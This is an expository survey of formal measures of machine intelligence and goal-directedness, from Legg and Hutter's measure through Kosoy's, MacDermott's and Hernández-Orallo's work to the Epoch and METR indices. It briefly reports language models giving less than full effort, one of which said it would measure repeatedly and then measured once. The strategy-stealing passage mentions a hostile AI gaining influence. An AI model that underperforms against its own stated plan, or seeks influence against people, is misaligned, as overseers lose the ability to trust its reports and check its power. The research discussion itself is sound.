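In the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo helped to develop, people or programs continue sequences such as "a, d, g, j", for which the answer is "m". The test reduces the dependence on the machine by using questions with one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so a modest change of machine is unlikely to change which answer is correct. Each question also has a measured complexity, which is 9 for this sequence. Legg and Hutter mainly criticised the C-test for leaving out exploration, because the answers don't influence what comes next.

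A more direct solution is to agree on a canonical set of environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite sum with a finite one:

I(π) = w₁P₁(π) + w₂P₂(π) + … + wₙPₙ(π)

Each P is the agent's performance on one task, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and each w is a weight for the task's difficulty. Anyone can calculate this for a list of tasks without a universal machine, but someone has to choose the tasks and the weights. Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided weighting by difficulty, which they point out is different from complexity. For example, an environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is easy, however complex it is.

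Publishing the list of tasks also encourages people to build systems specifically for those tasks. Legg and Hutter made this objection to a proposal to define intelligence as excelling at all established tests of human intelligence. A computer could contain a separate algorithm for each kind of question and be almost useless outside the tests. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but they must still resemble the problems the score is supposed to represent. The weights would matter less if agents that do well on some tasks also did well on most others, which is an empirical question.

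### Weights from the real world

The 2007 measure includes environments that we know are unlike ours. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a post on LessWrong, suggests updating the universal prior with data from our universe and averaging over goals, with more weight on simpler ones. Such a measure would be more informative about how powerful an agent will be here, which matters more for most purposes than how it would do under different laws of physics.

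Updating on data rules out environments that conflict with it, but not those that match everything observed so far and differ later. For example, an environment that has always behaved like ours but will punish a certain agent from tomorrow fits the data perfectly, so how seriously we take it still depends on the weights we started with.

A commenter on the post pointed to Ben Goertzel's "pragmatic general intelligence", an agent's ability to achieve goals "relative to prior distributions over goal and environment space". This definition makes the choice of weights explicit. The weights could reflect, for example, how often people in a certain country face each kind of problem. This is a sensible way to decide which assistant to buy. It also means the same agent could score differently in Norway and Nigeria, or in 1900 and today.

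Frequency may be the wrong basis for weighting problems too. People answer messages far more often than they fight fires, but someone choosing a household robot might care more about how it handles a fire. Weighting problems by importance requires deciding whose interests count and by how much, which is again a choice about goals.

### Rankings by contest

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents two at a time by treating the comparison as an election, in which each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there. One can't simply count the votes when there are infinitely many environments, so the paper uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which group wins for any way of dividing the environments into two groups.

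This method replaces the numerical weights with an ultrafilter. With some ultrafilters, a single environment, called a dictator, determines every comparison. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but nobody can write one down explicitly. The method is useful for proving general facts about how comparisons of intelligence could behave, but nobody could use it to score two real agents.

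Bill Hibbard proposed a different contest in 2011. One program, the predictor, tries to guess each next move of another, the evader, which tries to be unpredictable. The predictor wins if, from some point on, it guesses every move correctly. Hibbard grouped the evaders into levels by how fast their computing time may grow as the game goes on. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it can beat every evader.

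In Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent can build up a high score in simple environments. Under Hibbard's rule, a predictor can move up only by beating stronger evaders. However, a predictor that lost to a single evader at the lowest level would get the lowest rank, even if it beat all the others. The ranking also depends on where someone sets the boundaries between levels, since different boundaries can put two predictors on the same level or on different ones. And the ranking covers only one game, so we can learn little from it about how well an agent builds bridges.

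### How evenly power is spread across goals

An average also hides whether a method works equally well for every goal. This matters in AI safety for the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly the idea that people with AI systems that share their goals could copy any strategy a hostile AI might use to gain influence. The assumption could fail if training produced stronger systems for some goals than for others. For example, it might be easier to train an AI to make money than to improve people's lives.

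In *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, Evan Hubinger proposed training a separate system to pursue each utility function in a set, then calculating each system's optimisation power for its own goal. The baseline is a universal prior, which gives simpler policies more weight. The training method is compatible with strategy stealing if the standard deviation of these scores is small.

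Suppose one training method produces systems that score 30, 30 and 10 bits on three goals, and another produces systems that score 20, 21 and 19. The first has a higher average (23.3 bits against 20) but also a higher standard deviation (9.4 bits against 0.8). By Hubinger's criterion, the second is much more compatible with strategy stealing. The standard deviation measures how evenly power is distributed across goals but not how much there is, since a method whose systems all score zero would have a standard deviation of zero.

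Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that some of the spread may come from the goals. Any good policy for a complicated goal probably has to contain a description of that goal, which makes the policy longer and therefore rarer under the universal prior. This raises the score. Suppose the same algorithm scores 110 bits on a goal that takes 10 bits to describe and 150 bits on one that takes 50. The algorithm is no better at pursuing the second goal, and subtracting the length of each goal's description leaves 100 bits in both cases. Hubinger agreed that it was a good idea to correct for this. Kosoy makes the same kind of subtraction in her own measure, goal-directed intelligence, which she argues is nearly independent of the choice of universal machine.

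## Can an agent be scored without choosing its goals for it?

Specialists score poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure. One could instead score each agent on the goal it pursues best, but without further conditions everything would get a perfect score, because the goal could be defined as whatever the thing already is or does. A table perfectly meets the goal of being that exact table, and a random series of button presses perfectly meets the goal of producing that exact series.

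The same trick makes any policy optimal, using a goal that gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent has done exactly what the policy prescribes and 0 once it deviates. Contrived beliefs also work, like the dogmatic prior that keeps AIXI to a prescribed policy. Being optimal for some goal and some beliefs therefore doesn't distinguish a chess champion from a stone.

Researchers have tried to solve this triviality problem by charging for complicated goals and by restricting what a goal can be about.

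### Charging for the goal

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy credits an agent only to the extent that its policy is more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it. Description complexity alone seems unable to do this. "The best policy for this goal and these beliefs" already describes the policy, and is only slightly longer than the goal and beliefs themselves. But that description leaves out the work of finding the policy, so Kosoy added the cost of computing:

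C = length + a·log(running time) + b·(running memory) + c·log(training time) + d·(training memory)

Length means the length of the program that generates the agent, and training means all the computing that happens before the agent starts to act. The weights a to d are measured in bits of program length. Kosoy used logarithms of the times for the same reason that Alpcan and colleagues did in their measure of difficulty.

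Her measure, goal-directed intelligence, is

g(π) = max over U and ζ of [C_min − C(U) − D(ζ)]

Here π is the agent's policy, U is a goal expressed as a utility function, and ζ is a set of beliefs about the environment. C_min is the lowest cost of any policy that gets at least as much expected utility as π under those beliefs. C(U) is the cost of the goal, and D(ζ) is a penalty for the beliefs. A score of 100 means that, for some goal and beliefs, every policy that does as well as π has a cost at least 100 bits higher than C(U) + D(ζ).

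The costs in this table are invented. The "fixed list" policy takes its moves from a stored list of a million coin flips.

| Policy | Goal | Cheapest policy that does as well | Goal and beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Go program | Win at Go | 50,000 | 2,000 | 48,000 |
| Fixed list | Win at Go | 100 | 2,000 | −1,900 |
| Fixed list | Reproduce the list | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | About 0 |
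| Always pass | Always pass | 50 | 50 | About 0 |

The fixed list is far more complex than the Go program, but this doesn't raise its score. It plays Go so badly that a trivial program does as well, and the goal of reproducing the list is as complex as the list itself. The Go program scores highly because its goal is simple but its policy is complex. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a similar example. A mechanical description of the neural network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo would be mostly a large list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

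A reader objected that one can turn any policy into a goal by adding a short piece of code that checks whether the agent has followed it. Any way of compressing that goal would also compress the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy agreed that this is true of goals built this way, which is why they score about zero. But other goals can be much simpler than the policies that serve them, and the measure uses whichever goal gives the largest difference.

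Kosoy noted that, with the goal and beliefs fixed, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's with policies in place of outcomes. The baseline draws each policy with probability 2⁻ᶜ, where C is its complexity in bits. Suppose the simplest policy that does as well as the agent has complexity C_min = 40 bits, and three others that do as well have complexity 45. The chance of drawing one of the four corresponds to 39.9 bits, almost the same as C_min. The match is looser when many policies do as well: with a thousand others at 45 bits instead of three, the chance corresponds to only 35 bits.

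### The charge for beliefs

Kosoy's formula prevents cheating by hiding the policy in the goal but not by hiding it in the beliefs, although she wrote that neither was possible. The formula penalises the agent's beliefs ζ by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a universal prior ζ₀, D(ζ₀‖ζ), which is infinite if the agent rules out anything to which ζ₀ assigns positive probability.

Suppose an agent's beliefs give 1 per cent of their weight to ζ₀ and 99 per cent to a world that gives a steady reward until the agent departs from the list of a million coin flips, and nothing afterwards. These beliefs give every possibility at least a hundredth of the weight that ζ₀ gives it, so the divergence is at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, however long the list is. The goal of collecting reward also takes few bits to specify. But any policy that does as well has to reproduce almost the whole list, so the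 random list scores nearly a million bits.

A later version of the formula, which Xu and Rivera (2024) restate in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoids this:

g(π) = max over U and M of [K_min − K(U, M)]

K is description complexity, and M is a universal machine whose universal prior supplies the agent's beliefs. K_min is the length of the shortest program for a policy that does at least as well as π. The score now penalises beliefs that contain the list by about the list's description length, so the random policy scores close to zero again.

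This version doesn't penalise computation. Kosoy first thought that the measure needed such a penalty, but she withdrew that claim. If an agent starts from a universal prior, the best policy may be uncomputable. The description "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" then isn't a program, so it doesn't limit K_min. AIXI scores infinity because no computable policy does as well.

### Does the choice of machine still matter?

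The choice of universal machine can make an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure depend almost entirely on any single environment, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also points out. Kosoy claimed that changing the machine shifts goal-directed intelligence only by a constant.

For the later formula, the claim follows from the usual argument about imitating programs. If each of two machines can imitate the other with a program of 1,000 bits, switching between them changes K_min and K(U, M) by at most 1,000 bits each, so the score changes by at most 2,000. The machine M that supplies the beliefs doesn't add to this, because the formula already takes the maximum over all such machines.

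This improves on Legg and Hutter's measure, in which doing nothing can score close to the maximum. A policy always does at least as well as itself, so it can never score more than the length of its own program. Doing nothing takes only a few bits to describe, so it scores at most a few bits, whatever goal or beliefs we attribute to it.

But the constant matters for agents that people could build. In this example, changing the machine could lower one agent's score by 2,000 bits and raise another's by 2,000, so their ranking is certain to stay the same only if their scores differ by more than 4,000 bits.

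The same policies score infinity whichever machine is used. This has little practical use, because no program can carry out any of those policies and the measure ranks them all equally.

Ignoring how much computation an agent needs also gives odd results for finite agents. A short program can play perfect Go by searching every possible continuation, although it would never finish a game in practice. If the program needs 2,000 bits for the rules and another 300 for the search, perfect play scores only about 300 bits for the goal of winning at Go. A program that plays well within a time limit gets no credit for its speed.

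Adding a penalty for computing solves this, but someone has to set the penalty rates. Kosoy claimed that raising the rates can lower a score by at most a constant. She also thought, but wasn't certain, that a policy with an infinite score at low rates keeps it at higher ones. She suggested that if there is only one kind of resource, an agent could also be measured by the lowest rate at which its score becomes infinite. For agents with finite scores, someone still has to decide how many bits a doubling of running time counts for, much as they would when dividing by resources.

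### A specialist can outrank a generalist

Goal-directed intelligence is a maximum over goals, so an agent can score highly by serving just one goal exceptionally well. The strong Go program in the table scores 48,000 bits even if it can do nothing else.

The goal of an agent that plays ten games fairly well could be to win at whichever game comes up. If the skill for each game takes 3,000 bits beyond the rules, and the games have nothing in common, the agent scores about 30,000 bits and ranks below the Go specialist.

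If the games do have something in common, the generalist may score even lower. Suppose a compact learning method could master all ten games to the same standard with 8,000 bits, including those needed for training. C_min then falls, and the generalist's score for this goal drops to about 8,000, whether or not it uses that method. Because the score depends on the fewest bits that could achieve the same result, breadth adds to it only where it requires separate skills.

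An agent can be scored without anyone choosing its goal, but the score does not measure a general capability. Rewarding breadth would require averaging over goals, and someone would then have to decide how much weight each goal gets.

### Which of Kosoy's conjectures hold?

Kosoy conjectured that chance is unlikely to produce intelligence. If a random process generates policies, their average score should be at most proportional to how much description and computation the process requires. She thought one could also prove a weaker statement for the version that ignores computation, namely that any computable random process rarely produces very high scores.

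She also looked for a "hierarchy theorem", which would give an endless series of rising levels with at least one policy scoring between each level and the next. Without one, the scale might have large gaps. She left open how hard it is to calculate a policy's score, or to produce a policy with a given score. Xu and Rivera point out that the calculation requires maximising over all utility functions and all universal machines.

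Kosoy's most ambitious conjecture was that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. Formally, she conjectured that if two pairs of goals and beliefs both gave an agent a high enough score, the best policy for one pair would score almost perfectly on the other. She later said she thought this formal statement was false, though another version might work. A reader added that even a true version wouldn't identify the goal, because different goals can have the same best policy. Kosoy replied that she wanted to find behaviour that serves the agent's goal, not necessarily the goal itself.

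The distinction matters because she went on to use the measure to find agents and work out what they want. In her proposal for an AI that identifies its own user, a program's agency is

−log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well for U) − K(U)

and a goal is more probable the higher this number is. Suppose one goal takes 10 bits to describe, and a random policy would serve it as well as the program does once in 2³⁰ tries. That gives 20 bits. If another goal takes 25 bits and the odds are one in 2⁴⁰, it gives 15 bits. The first goal is then 2⁵, or 32, times as probable as the other.

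A reader of a summary of the proposal asked where the random policies come from. If every sequence of actions is equally likely, the triviality problem returns. Suppose a thermostat's program is 1,000 bits long and we record 5,000 of its on-or-off decisions. A random sequence would match them all once in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ tries, so the goal "act exactly like this thermostat" scores about 4,000 bits after subtracting the 1,000 or so needed to describe it, and the score grows with every further decision. If shorter programs get more weight, the thermostat's program comes up about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries, and the same goal scores nothing. Subtracting the length of the goal's description therefore works only if the random policies are drawn from a suitable distribution.

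### Agents or devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in treating something as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it does. Orseau and colleagues turned his idea into a statistical test. They compare two families of explanations for a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that maps its inputs to actions, while an agent pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. If both families are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

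P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent and M_device are the average probabilities that the explanations in each family give to the observed actions.

A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground, since the wish doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "switch on the heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

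Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of M_device and M_agent, so the lower number indicates the better explanation.

| Behaviour | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Better explanation |
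|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct route favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route took nearly twice as many steps as necessary, but it favours an agent by about 98,000 to 1 because it was longer and harder to explain as a reaction to walls. The test therefore doesn't measure how good the triangle is at reaching balloons.

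The verdict also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. As an agent with a fixed goal, it scored 92.1, much worse than the 64.5 it scored as a device (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent score fell to 30.3, which reversed the verdict. They call the resulting probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge.

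A universal prior would avoid listing the possible goals and rules by hand, but it almost erases the distinction between agents and devices. One of the devices is an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But agents in their framework incur no penalty for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest doubling the penalty for the goal's length, which shows how much the classification depends on the relative penalties for the two kinds of explanation.

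### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares goal-seeking with random behaviour instead of with devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour when we assume it is pursuing a certain goal.

They use the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfect, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level, they use the most random policy that gets that much expected utility. In a single decision like this one, it has the form

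p(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β is zero for random choice and higher for more reliable pursuit of the goal. The measure uses the β that predicts the mouse best, in this case the one that gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average natural logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. A coin toss would get −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

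In bits, these scores are 0.28 and 1. For a choice this simple, Garrabrant's measure would give the same scores if p and q were swapped in his formula. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the scores.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. The measure allows β to be negative, so reliable failure counts as equally good evidence that the mouse is responding to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score instead.

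They proved that a system scores zero for a goal it can't affect, and that the highest possible score is found by adding up the natural logarithm of the number of options at each decision. A mouse that makes ten choices between two options can score up to 6.9, ten times the maximum for a single choice. As with optimisation power, a larger problem allows a higher score.

An agent can be scored without naming its goal in advance, by taking its highest score over every utility function on some set of variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Those variables must exclude the system's own actions, or the score becomes trivial. Any predictable system gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does, so scoring a language model for producing its own text would mean little.

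With this approach, the observer chooses variables instead of a goal, but can't always use them to tell ends from means. If a mouse can affect next week only by affecting tomorrow, it will look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. If it is pursuing something the observer didn't measure, it may look aimless.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff along the top edge and wind that sometimes blows the agent upwards. They extended the goal from one square to four and scored a perfect policy for each version.

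| Squares in the goal | Score for the real goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies were perfect, but their scores for the real goal differed by more than a factor of two. A larger goal is generally easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. The scores in the last column stay high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal explains that better than the real one. When the real goal was a single square, the search for the best goal found one that explained the policy less well than the real goal did. This can happen because the method guarantees only a lower bound.

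In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues mixed random moves into the policy. With one random move in ten, the score for the real goal was only 2.4, and with five in ten it was 0.2. Here a less capable policy gets a lower score, but only because its behaviour is harder to predict from the goal. They describe the score as evidence about goal-directedness, and warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the grid.

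### Separating trying from being able

Later work has tried to separate an agent's effort from its ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its own capability that an agent uses:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result)

In one experiment, researchers asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a tool that gave noisy measurements of each block's height. They separately tested how accurately each model could measure a block, and used the result to predict how tall a tower it could build if it tried.

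Suppose random choice gives a tower of 15 cm. A model that could build an 18 cm tower but stops at 16.5 cm scores 0.5, while a model that builds a 16 cm tower, the tallest it can, scores 1. GD is designed not to measure power, so the model with the shorter tower can get the higher score.

Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full effort. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. But the prompt set the goal, so a model that stopped early may have been pursuing another aim from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

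Xu and Rivera asked whether a policy is more likely to come from optimising a random reward function than from choosing actions at random. They trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. In small artificial worlds, the classifiers associated goal-directedness with policies that kept many options open and rarely stayed in the same state. In a simulated taxi game, however, a classifier gave about the same ratings after Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

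Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and other models may fit equally well. Some of their counterexamples are weak objections to maximum entropy goal-directedness. Suppose we test whether a mouse is seeking cheese. If there is no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy gets the same utility and scores zero. That score is correct, because the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence about its goal.

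Their objection about how precisely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. An observer can separate these goals by offering other food, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. Penalising complexity favours the simplest goal that fits the mouse's behaviour, but which goal is simplest depends on the language the observer uses to describe goals.

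Looking inside the system may help. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that moved through grids towards a goal square. Mirroring or rotating a grid did not significantly affect the model's performance. But in grids with a useless key, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the key was a second goal or the model had a habit of treating keys as useful.

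Arghal and colleagues then trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map, so a move that looks aimless on the real grid may be sensible on the model's own map. This method lets researchers check an agent's beliefs directly, whereas Kosoy's formula uses whichever beliefs make the agent's behaviour look best. The researchers still supplied the goal in these experiments by telling the model which square to reach.

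## Do abilities on different problems rise and fall together?

An average over many problems needs weights, and different weights can put different agents first. But an agent that beats another on every problem has the higher average under any weights. All search methods tie when every possible problem counts equally, yet people care about only a small part of those problems. If agents that do well on some of the problems people care about also tend to do well on the rest, a single number can summarise their abilities, though no definition guarantees this.

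The tendency has to be strong to settle most comparisons between agents. Suppose every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If one person ranks agents by their average on five of the tests and another person uses the other five, the two averages have a correlation of 0.83. With scores that follow a bell curve, the two rankings still disagree about nearly 20 per cent of pairs of agents. If the correlations between tests are only 0.1, the rankings disagree about almost 40 per cent of pairs, not far from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Using more tests reduces the disagreement. With 50 tests on each side and correlations of 0.5, it falls to about 6 per cent.

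### The general factor

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on others. He inferred a hidden quantity behind all the scores, the general factor or g. In the simplest model,

score on test i = aᵢ × g + sᵢ

where aᵢ is how strongly the test depends on g, and sᵢ is a part that belongs to that test alone. If g and all the scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their two values of a. For example, tests with values of 0.8 and 0.6 have a correlation of 0.48. Researchers observe the correlations and work backwards to the values of a, a method called factor analysis.

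Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *I.G* that the g factor describes a population and a set of tests, and that other people or other tests could give a stronger or weaker one. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an arithmetic test and get the same scores on a vocabulary test, so the correlation is 1. If we add five copies of a calculator program that scores 5 in arithmetic and 0 in vocabulary, the correlation falls to −0.2, although nobody's score has changed. Software is so easy to copy that it is hard to say what its natural population would be.

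Test designers leave out questions that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong, because those questions don't measure differences between people. A correlation between two tests therefore describes differences within the range of difficulty the designers chose.

Psychologists can still estimate how much g each person has. But they can't tell from a high estimate whether the person succeeds at most kinds of task or excels at nearly all of them and always fails at one.

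### Separating capability from generality

Hernández-Orallo illustrates this problem with two agents that have the same average.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The variance of an agent's scores can measure how general the agent is if the tasks are equally hard. Agent A looks more general by this measure, with a variance of 0.002 compared with 0.16 for B. But if task 3 is far harder than the others, B has solved everything up to its limit, while A keeps making mistakes on easy tasks.

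He and four coworkers later built an example in which the verdict does reverse. Two agents each attempt 24 questions, grouped into six tasks, and both average 0.625. One gets some questions right in every task, while the other fails two tasks completely. Sorting the questions by difficulty and subject shows that the first agent gets every question in one subject wrong, even the easy ones. The second does well on easy questions in all subjects and fails mostly on hard ones.

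Hernández-Orallo therefore counts an agent as general if it solves all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. Effort spent on one kind of problem is not available for another, but an agent with a limited brain or computer can still be general by this definition, because it does not have to solve the hard problems.

To turn this into numbers, let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Then

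capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows as the agent misses easier tasks and solves harder ones instead. Generality also has a rescaled version that runs from −1 to 1. Here are three invented agents on tasks with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10.

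| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

All three solve half of the tasks, so their averages are equal, and so are the variances of their results.

An agent's spread describes how gradually its success rate falls as problems get harder. If the fall follows the cumulative form of a bell curve, the spread is that bell curve's standard deviation. Two of Hernández-Orallo's simulated agents have a capability of 10.5, but one has a spread of about 2 and the other a spread of 0.25. The first agent's success rate falls from 84 per cent at difficulty 8.5 to 16 per cent at 12.5. Almost all of the second agent's fall happens between 10 and 11, so it is much easier to predict which problems it will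 solve.

When two agents are perfectly general on the same scale of difficulty, the more capable one solves every task the other solves. It therefore ranks higher for any choice of tasks and any weights, as long as the tasks include some that only it can solve. A single scale needs this consistent order, which is far from universal even among programs built to be versatile. In a competition for general video-game-playing programs, different algorithms did best on different games.

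Without perfect generality, the scale used to measure difficulty can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 5, and another solves half the tasks up to difficulty 12. Their capabilities are 5 and 6. If we replace each difficulty h with log₂(1 + h), which keeps the tasks in the same order, their capabilities become 2.6 and 1.9, so the first agent now ranks higher.

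### Tests on people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and his coworkers calculated both measures for several groups. In one study, 496 people attempted 23 mazes, trying to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. Difficulty depended on features such as maze size and dot density. The average generality was 0.31 on the scale from −1 to 1, and 13 per cent of the people scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variation in results, so the population had no dominant general factor, even though some of its members were very general.

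Another study used results from 48 people and 12 computer systems on 35 letter series of the C-test kind. Its measure of difficulty adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time, much like Alpcan and colleagues' measure. People averaged 0.45 for generality, which is notable because the difficulties came from a theory of computation rather than from people's results. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns reached very high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed arithmetic patterns but failed easy ones that followed other patterns.

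For object recognition, the researchers reused data from 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. In each trial, a distorted picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the participant or network then chose which of two objects it had shown. People had the highest capability and generality. On the least distorted pictures, both people and macaques always scored above 60 per cent, and none of the networks matched that consistency. The networks dated from 2018 or before, so the comparison provides little evidence about current systems.

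Ten rats had to tell a new odour from those they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours in a session. Most of the rats had low generality, meaning that their success depended only weakly on how many odours they had to remember, so a memory limit described their ability poorly. Researchers often assume such a limit when they score this task by how many correct answers a rat gives before its first mistake, as if its memory worked perfectly until it was full.

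The last example shows how much the measure of difficulty matters. The researchers analysed 419 computer classifiers that sorted 150 irises into three species. One measure of a flower's difficulty is how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. By this measure, the most capable classifier was a neural network. Another measure is how many conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. By that measure, the most capable classifier was a linear discriminant, a simpler statistical method, even though the flowers and the classifiers' answers were the same.

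Without an independent measure of difficulty, one can count a task as hard when most agents fail it. The researchers did this for chess competitions and video games, among others. But the scores then depend on which other agents took part, as with the g factor.

### Are abler agents less general?

Spearman also suspected that g is stronger in less able groups, an idea now called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If it holds, test results are more weakly correlated among abler people, and a single number summarises their results less well. This matters for any scale meant to include very capable systems.

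Hernández-Orallo and his coworkers tested a version of the law by asking whether generality falls as capability rises. The correlation between the two was 0.03 in the mazes, 0.36 for the people who did the letter series, and 0.92 for object recognition. It was negative for the irises, but only with the measure based on similar flowers. They concluded that their results did not support the law.

The 0.92 deserves little weight because it comes from a comparison of eight groups and, as the researchers acknowledge, the narrow range of difficulties may have produced it. Their version of the law also differs from Spearman's. Equally capable and perfectly general agents would all get the same results, leaving no variation from which to extract a g factor. Correlations between tests can therefore disappear while every agent stays general. The studies are better evidence about individuals. On these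 tasks, there was usually no sign that more capable people were more specialised.

### Putting AI systems on one scale

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, standard tests for AI, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the method notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a technique from psychological testing, to put models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale. It can estimate a model's ability from whichever benchmarks the model has been tested on.

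The index combines benchmark results into one number whether or not they rise and fall together, and this works well if they do. But suppose a model performs at a level of 150 in coding and 130 in writing. It will rank above a model that performs at 145 in both if nine in ten of the benchmarks used to test it are for coding, and below that model if they are evenly divided between coding and writing.

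The best scores on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and growth on METR's measure sped up later in 2024. But the fact that both measures show faster progress is weak evidence that they rank models the same way. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on different problems will correlate strongly across a mix of old and new models, even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths.

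METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within METR's tasks, the time people need only partly predicts how hard a task is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

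A few tasks could change the ranking of models with similar scores. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so getting better at hard tasks can lower a model's horizon for 80 per cent reliability, as METR (2026) acknowledges. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where the work required judgement, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

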